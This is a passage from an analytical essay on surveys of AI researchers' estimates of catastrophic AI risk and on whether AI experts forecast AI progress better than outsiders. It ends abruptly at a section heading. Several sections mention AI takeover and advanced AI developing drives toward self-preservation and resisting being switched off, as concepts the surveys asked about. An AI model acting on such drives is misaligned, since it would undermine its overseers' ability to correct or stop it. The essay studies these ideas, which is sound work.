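The 18 per cent is the average probability that respondents gave to catastrophe. Some reports mistook it for the share of experts who expected catastrophe, as in *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), an article on the website of the computer security company Sophos. Sophos also wrote that the Oxford researchers had surveyed 550 experts, but that is the number they invited.

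The difference matters for the majority claim. The average would be 18 per cent if 31 of the 170 respondents had been certain of catastrophe and the other 139 had ruled it out, in which case most of the experts would see no danger. It would also be 18 per cent if every respondent had given that answer, and then all of them would see a serious danger.

The overall average also depends on who was in the sample. The conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. People who travel to a meeting on artificial general intelligence probably take the idea more seriously than most of their colleagues. The Greek association and the most cited authors better represent ordinary researchers, and their 55 replies average about 7 per cent, which is well below the overall average but hardly a dismissal. The most cited authors on average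 gave a further 13 per cent chance to a result that was bad "on balance" and 60 per cent to a good or extremely good one.

Even the 8 per cent for the most cited authors is unreliable. It comes from 29 people, so a single answer of 100 per cent could have raised it by more than three points. The invitation also said that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence*, which may have put off people who thought the subject silly. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to reply to "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They compared only the dates these three gave for human-level AI, so the comparison does not show whether the majority who did not reply were less worried.

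The poll ended a year before Hawking's article in the *Independent*, so, unlike in later surveys, none of the worry it recorded can have come from the three famous warnings. Researchers had given similar answers forty years earlier. Müller and Bostrom recall that in about 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

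### Etzioni's question about dates

Etzioni thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people, and in March 2016 he tried to do better. On his behalf the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, by a research group that also runs surveys of its own, gives the details. The single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

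| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He inferred this from the dates they predicted by calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Because 74 of the 80 Fellows had answered "more than 25 years" or "never", 92.5 per cent of them seemed to agree with him.

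But the survey had no question about a threat. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 and thought it would probably kill everybody would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2060 and thought it would cure most diseases, or one who expected it in 2500 and had no opinion about its effects. People who expect it late can also be worried about it, as Bensinger had told Brooks. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers who wanted more safety research said they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to.

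Two of the results bear on the warnings. None of the Fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, so their answers gave no support to Musk's deleted comment, if he meant superintelligence. The 20 who answered "never" rejected something that all three men thought possible, but they were a quarter of those who replied. Gates's "few decades" is consistent with the answer most of the others chose.

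Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the survey and had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom, who also expected a late arrival, would have been counted the same way. Dafoe and Russell asked whether we should also ignore catastrophic climate change if most experts expected it to be more than 25 years away. They added that the headline "could just as easily have been" that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

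Like Bensinger before them, they objected that Bostrom's case did not rest on an early date, and that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked leading researchers about danger. By their count, more than half of the most cited authors who replied to Bostrom's poll gave at least a 15 per cent chance to an outcome that was either bad on balance or an existential catastrophe. Unlike the averages, this figure is a share of people, but it combines the two bad outcomes. A researcher who gave 14 per cent to a disappointing future with mass unemployment and 1 per cent to extinction would be in that majority, though few people would say that he agreed with Hawking.

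Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had already accepted an apology by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, which he said his article had offered. He attributed the remaining disagreements to "details and the intricacies of the arguments" and did not explain how a question about dates could show what the Fellows thought about danger. Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case. The magazine's page later carried a milder headline, that most experts say AI "isn't as much of a threat as you might think", but the survey doesn't support that claim either.

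Etzioni could have made the more modest claim that most leading researchers did not consider superintelligence urgent. A different survey from the same year supports that claim much better than his own does.

### Asking thousands of authors

That survey was the first of a series by AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, instead of choosing experts by reputation. About a fifth replied. Like Müller and Bostrom, the group asked respondents to divide their probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median answer for that worst category was 5 per cent. AI Impacts reported that nearly half wanted more safety research, and only 11 per cent thought the field already gave it too much priority.

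The survey also described Russell's problem of a machine whose objective leaves out something that people value. Most respondents accepted that the problem was real, but very few placed it among the most important in the field. According to Slate Star Codex, 22 per cent said that working on it at that time was much less valuable than working on other problems, and 41 per cent said it was less valuable. Only about 8 per cent called it more valuable or much more valuable.

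The typical researcher in 2016 saw a one-in-twenty chance of something like extinction, but did not think the risk was the best thing to work on. Critics were right that the field did not share Musk's urgency, but Sofge was wrong to call genuine AI researchers unworried. The chance they saw was 500,000 times the limit that Price suggested for a technology that could destroy the species. Nearly half the field also agreed with the *Independent* article that there should be more research.

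Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, when 738 people replied, and again in October 2023. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues and paid those who took part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

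In the same survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of them, about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. A journalist could have quoted anyone in this group on either side of the debate, which is probably one reason lists of quotations settled so little in 2015.

Respondents were also less dismissive of runaway improvement than Hawking's critics had been. The survey set out an argument for a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. Respondents were more cautious on two related questions. On one of them, the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent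 chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level.

### Is the 5 per cent real?

Many AI researchers disliked the 2023 survey, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He also objected that people answering a survey do not carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most requests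 from strangers. She suspected that the people who reply are more junior or keener to be heard, and she pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Others noted that AI Impacts had taken money from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which regards AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity.

The low response rate is the most obvious weakness. In the worst case, every researcher who did not reply would have put the chance of such an outcome below 10 per cent, and only 6 to 8 per cent of the 20,000 would have put it at 10 per cent or more. That would still be well over a thousand published researchers, but a small minority.

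AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, contains good evidence that the truth is far from that worst case. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have decided whether to reply based on their views about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95 per cent reached the end. Only about 10 per cent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. When Grace looked only at people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was still 5 per cent, so activists cannot have produced that number.

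However, the option for "very little" thought came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, the 5 per cent may have little to do with their knowledge of AI. It could be what an educated person writes down when something seems unlikely but possible. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which is evidence against the idea that more reflection makes the worry disappear, but doesn't show that reflection makes the number accurate.

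Van Erven and Dietterich were right to worry about wording. Three random groups of respondents got different versions of the question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer to the broadest version, about AI advances in general, was 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2 per cent among 1,321 respondents, so a minority must have given very high numbers. The median for a narrower version, which counted only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, was 10 per cent, even though the narrower risk is part of the broader one and cannot be more likely. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10, but the result is still a reason not to treat either figure as a measurement.

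AI Impacts also acknowledges that some respondents had in mind terrible outcomes other than extinction, and that "risk of extinction" is therefore a misleading summary. People asked for a percentage may also not think to answer with a number as small as 0.001. In a different study, which Grace discusses, participants gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that somebody who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. That seems right for the median, but it doesn't explain away the whole effect.

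How respondents are recruited can matter far more than any of this. More than two years after the AI researchers were surveyed, the 2026 paper put a slightly different version of the question to people who had come to a public event at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, around ten times that of the researchers. Despite the differences in wording and timing, the main lesson is that volunteers with an interest in a topic are a poor guide to what other people think. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find, which is the best protection against this problem that any survey of AI researchers has used.

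### Why the researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Of the respondents, two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. He had recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship.

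About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Academics and industry respondents also agreed on average, so the result doesn't depend on the safety researchers in the sample. But 43 per cent of all respondents thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people exaggerate the danger. These views are compatible, and together they are close to what LeCun and Bengio were saying in 2015.

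Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first regarded AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that we could always switch off a machine that misbehaved. People in the second expected advanced AI to be more like an agent and to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first cluster resembles Etzioni's position, and the second resembles Russell's.

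He also tested how well respondents knew the ideas behind the worry. One was instrumental convergence, the usual name for Russell's point that a capable system will try to stay in existence whatever its task. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents, and 70 per cent of the academics, had never heard the term or knew it only by name. (Field states in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which doesn't fit his table.) A third of all respondents had never heard of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what people want, or knew it only by name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

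Field concludes that better communication should begin with teaching the concepts. That may be right, but his survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. People who think a danger is far-fetched don't read much about it, and the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry more, could account for some of the correlation. A researcher might also understand why a machine would resist being switched off without knowing the specialist term for it. The most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

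The result weakens one use of the majority claim. A survey of AI researchers carries weight because they are supposed to have examined the question, but many of Field's respondents had at most heard the name of an argument that people worried about AI consider central. Scott Alexander had suspected this in 2015. Most of the respondents may not have read more about controlling advanced AI than Gates had.

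### From 2016 to 2026

Between 2016 and 2023 AI went from playing Go to writing essays, and researchers brought forward their dates for human-level machines. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent in all three AI Impacts surveys, but their support for safety research grew, bringing them closer to the view of Hawking and his co-authors. Slightly less than half wanted more of it in 2016, and by 2023 Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that it should have a higher priority.

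Evidence from after 2023 is harder to compare. Grace ran her survey a fourth time in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, when a journal published the paper on the 2023 survey. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025). The team concluded that a few powerful people, some of them self-proclaimed experts, were drowning out the wide range of views among researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), a team member answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The team had asked researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk.

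That finding about priorities is important, and it supports the complaint that the press gives extinction more attention than researchers do. But it is compatible with the 5 per cent median. A researcher who thinks that AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a one-in-twenty chance of ending civilisation may well name misinformation as the greater worry. Asking people what worries them most doesn't reveal whether they see an existential risk, and Etzioni's question about timing had the same limitation. The UCL survey also had a response rate of 4 per cent, according to Grace, who thinks its method worse than her own in most ways. Her point about the response rates is fair, although she has an interest in defending her rival survey.

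The most recent survey, reported in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026), found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. How well this represents the whole field depends on who received the questions and who ignored them. The question was also about policy, and a researcher might want a slowdown because of a 5 per cent risk, a 50 per cent risk or lost jobs. Even so, Etzioni could tell Metz in 2018 that worry about superintelligence was a fringe position among AI scientists, and that would be very hard to say now. The 2026 figure cannot show that Sofge was wrong in 2015, because the relevant evidence is the polls of 2012 to 2016. Those polls show a field that was mostly hopeful and in no hurry, and that gave catastrophe a probability of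 roughly 5 to 8 per cent.

A larger sample or a better response rate would make these figures a more accurate record of opinion, but would not show that the opinion was well founded. Thousands of respondents can make the same mistake if they learned from the same teachers and read the same news, and a survey collects their numbers without their reasons. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that the people they questioned are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The same people gave dates about seventy years apart for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job, although the two milestones are nearly identical.

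## Whether AI researchers forecast AI better than outsiders

Sofge and Naam assumed that people who work in AI are better judges of where it is going, and by 2017 Brooks was arguing the same thing. One can test this claim about skill by comparing dated predictions with what happened. People have made plenty of predictions since 1950 about when machines will match human beings.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

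The best-known attempt to compare experts' and outsiders' forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It drew on 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found in a literature search for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, and the 50 per cent year if it named one. If it dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

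Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts' predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody was an "AI expert" when it came to predicting dates.

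They also tested the theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The predictions didn't support it. Of 55 people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had named a date within five years of their expected death. The predictions better fit the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Bostrom, in a passage that MIRI quotes in its reply to Brooks, called two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". Twenty years is soon enough to get attention and long enough for several breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment if the forecast is wrong.

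Armstrong and Sotala wrote that chief executives, historians, physicists and mathematicians are generally no more accurate about AI than anybody else, "no matter how stellar they are in their own field". Their list includes Musk as a chief executive and Hawking as a physicist. They thought readers should judge a non-expert's prediction only by the reasons given for it, and suggested asking whether it would be any more or less convincing if the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber had made it.

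### The misread column

The finding that Brooks relied on in 2014 rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. It had a column for how each person reached their prediction, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". That label seems to have meant either that an expert had offered only an intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. It appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper.

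An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people appeared in both groups: Ray Kurzweil, Irving Good, Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Brooks himself. Repeated names made up only just over a tenth of the data, but Grace found other people who seemed to be in the wrong group, and concluded that the comparison showed very little about experts.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people did for a living.

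| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Grace's group also removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not really about human-level AI, which left 65 predictions. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The last two figures come from only six predictions each. Futurists expected human-level AI early, but the remaining outsiders expected it later than any other group, which doesn't fit the idea that outsiders worry because they think AI is closer than insiders do.

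Grace's correction showed that the groups held different opinions, but not whose were better, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers may give early dates because of beliefs that led them into the field, rather than because of what they learned there.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but denied that it made the experts' predictions reliable. He argued that the experts still disagreed widely, that many of their past predictions had failed, and that psychologists had found that people rarely become good at tasks of this kind. On the disagreement, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that if predictions differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, but their average could still be informative.

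The failed forecasts of the past also came partly from people who liked making predictions. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. Most of the computer scientists whom Donald Michie polled in about 1972 did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The enthusiasts of the period are much better known. In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Their proposal is one of five predictions examined in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up study by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Another is by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in the 1960s that the field's methods would soon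 run into trouble, and who was closer to the truth than the organisers. The study's lessons include the general overconfidence of experts.

### When experience makes a good forecaster

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professional intuition fails, and another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that, to their surprise, they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's judgment. Experience produces skill if the environment contains reliable signs of what will happen and the expert has enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

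Nurses in a unit for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen many sick babies and had soon learned which ones got worse. A stock picker doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. He may feel as sure as the nurse does, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

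They also found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. The same is probably true of AI researchers. A researcher who trains a model finds out fairly quickly whether it works, and may do this hundreds of times in a career. That is good practice for judging which method to try next, or what a product will be able to do in a year. But human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, and someone who predicts it for 2060 will get no useful feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala compared this kind of prediction with a list of conditions under which experts do well or badly. The only clearly favourable condition they found was that people expect some errors.

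They added that hard work is easier to forecast than insight. A manager can estimate how long a large team will need to make a video game because people have made many games before. If human-level AI needs new ideas, nobody can make a similar estimate for it. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

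The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields over periods of one to five years. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he summed up the main finding as serious overconfidence. Fame seems to make it worse. Menand's review of the book, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's remark that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight". This counts against Musk, but also against any AI researcher whom journalists regularly ask for predictions.

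Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's results to mean that long-range political forecasting was "simply impossible". Tetlock later found that this was too strong. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, went back to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

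(f − x)²

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

Expertise can help with forecasts over 25 years, but it depends on the subject. Perhaps it helped with nuclear weapons because a weapons programme takes a long time and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise. The specialists also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the non-specialists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger they studied. The samples included only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Also, several countries had already built nuclear weapons,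 whereas nobody has watched a human-level AI being developed.

### Experts against superforecasters

Tetlock's later work identified superforecasters, people from many occupations who had been unusually accurate in forecasting competitions. If knowledge of AI is what counts, AI experts should beat them at predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, got a chance to find out in 2022, when it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. By 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. Four of these concerned how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for gifted school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually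 happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, but the experts were less wrong on all four questions. They gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The questions were far from independent, because the same advances in language models decided all four, so the result is closer to one success than to four. Had they been independent, multiplying the ratios would show that the experts' forecasts fitted events about 65 times as well.

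Another possible explanation for the experts' lead is that they simply expected more from technology in general, which helped them on AI but hurt them on hydrogen. Both groups were too optimistic on the tournament's green technology questions. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that assumed every trend would continue.

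This is the best direct evidence for the assumption behind the credentials objection, and it supports the assumption a little. It does not support the critics' argument in 2015 that outsiders overestimated AI because they did not understand how hard it was, since the skilled outsiders here underestimated AI by more than the experts did. Superforecasters are not much like Hawking or Musk, though, because they earn the title by forecasting well and neither man had such a record.

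Forecasters do much better when they look only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model reached 40.7. They were also very close on a test of machine-learning research. But they expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached about $30 billion. Most of them were worried about catastrophe, and they expected public concern about technology to grow much more than it did. They may have forecast benchmarks well because benchmarks give the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary. They were worse at predicting how companies and the public would respond, which is a separate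 subject from AI.

### The long forecasts in late 2026

Musk's prediction is the easiest to score. The ten years he allowed in his deleted comment ended in November 2024 without a disaster caused by the general kind of AI he had in mind. Etzioni's Fellows did better. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026. Gates's "few decades" have not yet passed.

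Researchers have also been too cautious. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 AI Impacts survey, reported that respondents gave machines an even chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026. Chatbots were doing so by 2023. Respondents also expected machines to drive trucks better than people by 2027 and to work as surgeons by 2053, but it is too early to judge those forecasts. The evidence so far suggests that they expected AI to write well only a few years later than it did.

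Shane Legg of DeepMind made a bolder prediction in a blog post at the end of 2011, saying that the most likely year for human-level AI was 2025 and that the average of his estimates was 2028. 2025 has passed without general agreement that such a machine exists. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he still thought it more likely than not that a basic form of human-level AI would arrive before 2028. If it does, his forecast will be one of the field's most impressive. It would still be only one forecast, from a man who was building the technology, and we remember it partly because events so far have tended to support it.

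Other experts still disagree with Legg, even after twelve years of rapid progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the median member of an expert panel expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists. That is more than twenty years later than Legg's date.

Brooks's "centuries" will be impossible to confirm in the lifetime of anybody now alive, but one can work out how confident a person would have to be to say it. Suppose that human-level AI has the same chance *p* of arriving in each year. The chance that it arrives within *T* years is then

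1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

A 1 per cent chance each year comes to 63 per cent within a century. To be 90 per cent sure that it will not arrive within two hundred years, one must put the yearly chance at about 1 in 1,900. The chance probably varies from year to year, but the calculation shows how much one must know to predict "centuries". Brooks did not know that much in 2014, and such a low number has become much harder to defend since.

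The best evidence is how long AI systems can now work by themselves. The evaluation group METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Brooks had said that with spectacular luck AI would have the intentionality of a lizard by about 2044. A program that does several days of a software engineer's work is in some sense pursuing a goal, and a lizard could not do that work.

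Brooks could reply that he meant a lizard's ability to find food, escape from predators and cope with a world that nobody has tidied up for it, and robots are still poor at much of this. In January 2018 he published *My Dated Predictions*, a list that he has scored every January since. He predicted that good robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Those dates were more useful than "centuries" because people can check them while they still remember what he said. So far they look reasonable. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the latest AI100 study had listed embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the field's great open challenges. His experience seems to have served him well on robots, which he had spent his life building, and badly on what software would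 do without them, as one would expect if expertise is fractionated.

Software has become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that the best models were about as accurate as superforecasters on the institute's test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new models with answers superforecasters gave in a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound. The institute was planning a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

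### A proof that few people expected so soon

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, or LEAP (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of this happening by 2027 and a 20 per cent chance by 2030. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers.

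On 20 November 2026, about fourteen months after the panel answered, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had found with some human guidance. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

An event with a 10 per cent chance happens one time in ten, so the proof does not show that 10 per cent was a foolish answer. Some of those who gave low forecasts had also considered the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. But others gave reasons that now look wrong. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics "at all", and several thought it would take an entirely new type of system. Another cited the president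 of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. The president knew the mathematics very well, but the question was also about AI. Those who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had said in January of that year that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Hassabis had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but he was nearer the truth on the general question of what AI could soon do in mathematics.

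Experts in AI had no visible advantage over the public here. A stricter question would not have made the matter easy either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people had predicted when an AI "operating independently" would settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035, with a quarter of the probability before 2030. The Riemann proof may not count because of Alpöge's guidance.

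### What a wrong date can show

The story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which Russell had held against Brooks, doesn't show how often leading experts are confidently wrong about their own subject. It is therefore a weak reason to treat the Clay Institute's president as another Rutherford. People repeat the story because Rutherford was wrong, and nobody tells stories about the physicists who rightly dismissed perpetual motion machines. To learn how reliable an expert's "impossible" is, one would have to collect the dismissals that held up as well as those that failed.

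AI researchers have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Bostrom observed that sceptics had repeatedly said machines would never do something that machines then did, but that researchers more often underestimated how hard it was to make a system work reliably in the real world. Between 2014 and 2026 the larger errors were underestimates of progress, at least for software, so someone who had concluded from the earlier history that AI always disappoints would have forecast badly.

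Even if every sceptic had been wrong about dates, that would not prove the warnings of catastrophe right. The chance of an AI catastrophe this century is roughly the chance that very powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then leads to catastrophe. Suppose a reader in 2014 put the first at 20 per cent and the second at 5 per cent, for a total of 1 per cent. If the progress since then raises the first to 80 per cent, the total rises to 4 per cent, which is a good reason to take the subject more seriously. But the second number stays at 5 per cent unless the reader has evidence about whether people can control such systems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis provides very little of it.

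The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers to their estimates of the long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. If the people who were most accurate about the near future had also been the most worried about extinction, or the least, that would have been some reason to trust their view of the longer term.

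## The complaint about hype and the studies of who was heard

The attention claim is that Hawking, Musk and Gates were heard because they were famous, and that this had bad effects. It may take decades to learn whether their warnings were right, but the warnings could do harm long before then. Researchers worried that people would expect too much of AI, and that its funding would collapse when it disappointed them. They also worried that governments would regulate AI too early, and that the public would lose interest in the harm it was already doing.

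### The fear of another AI winter

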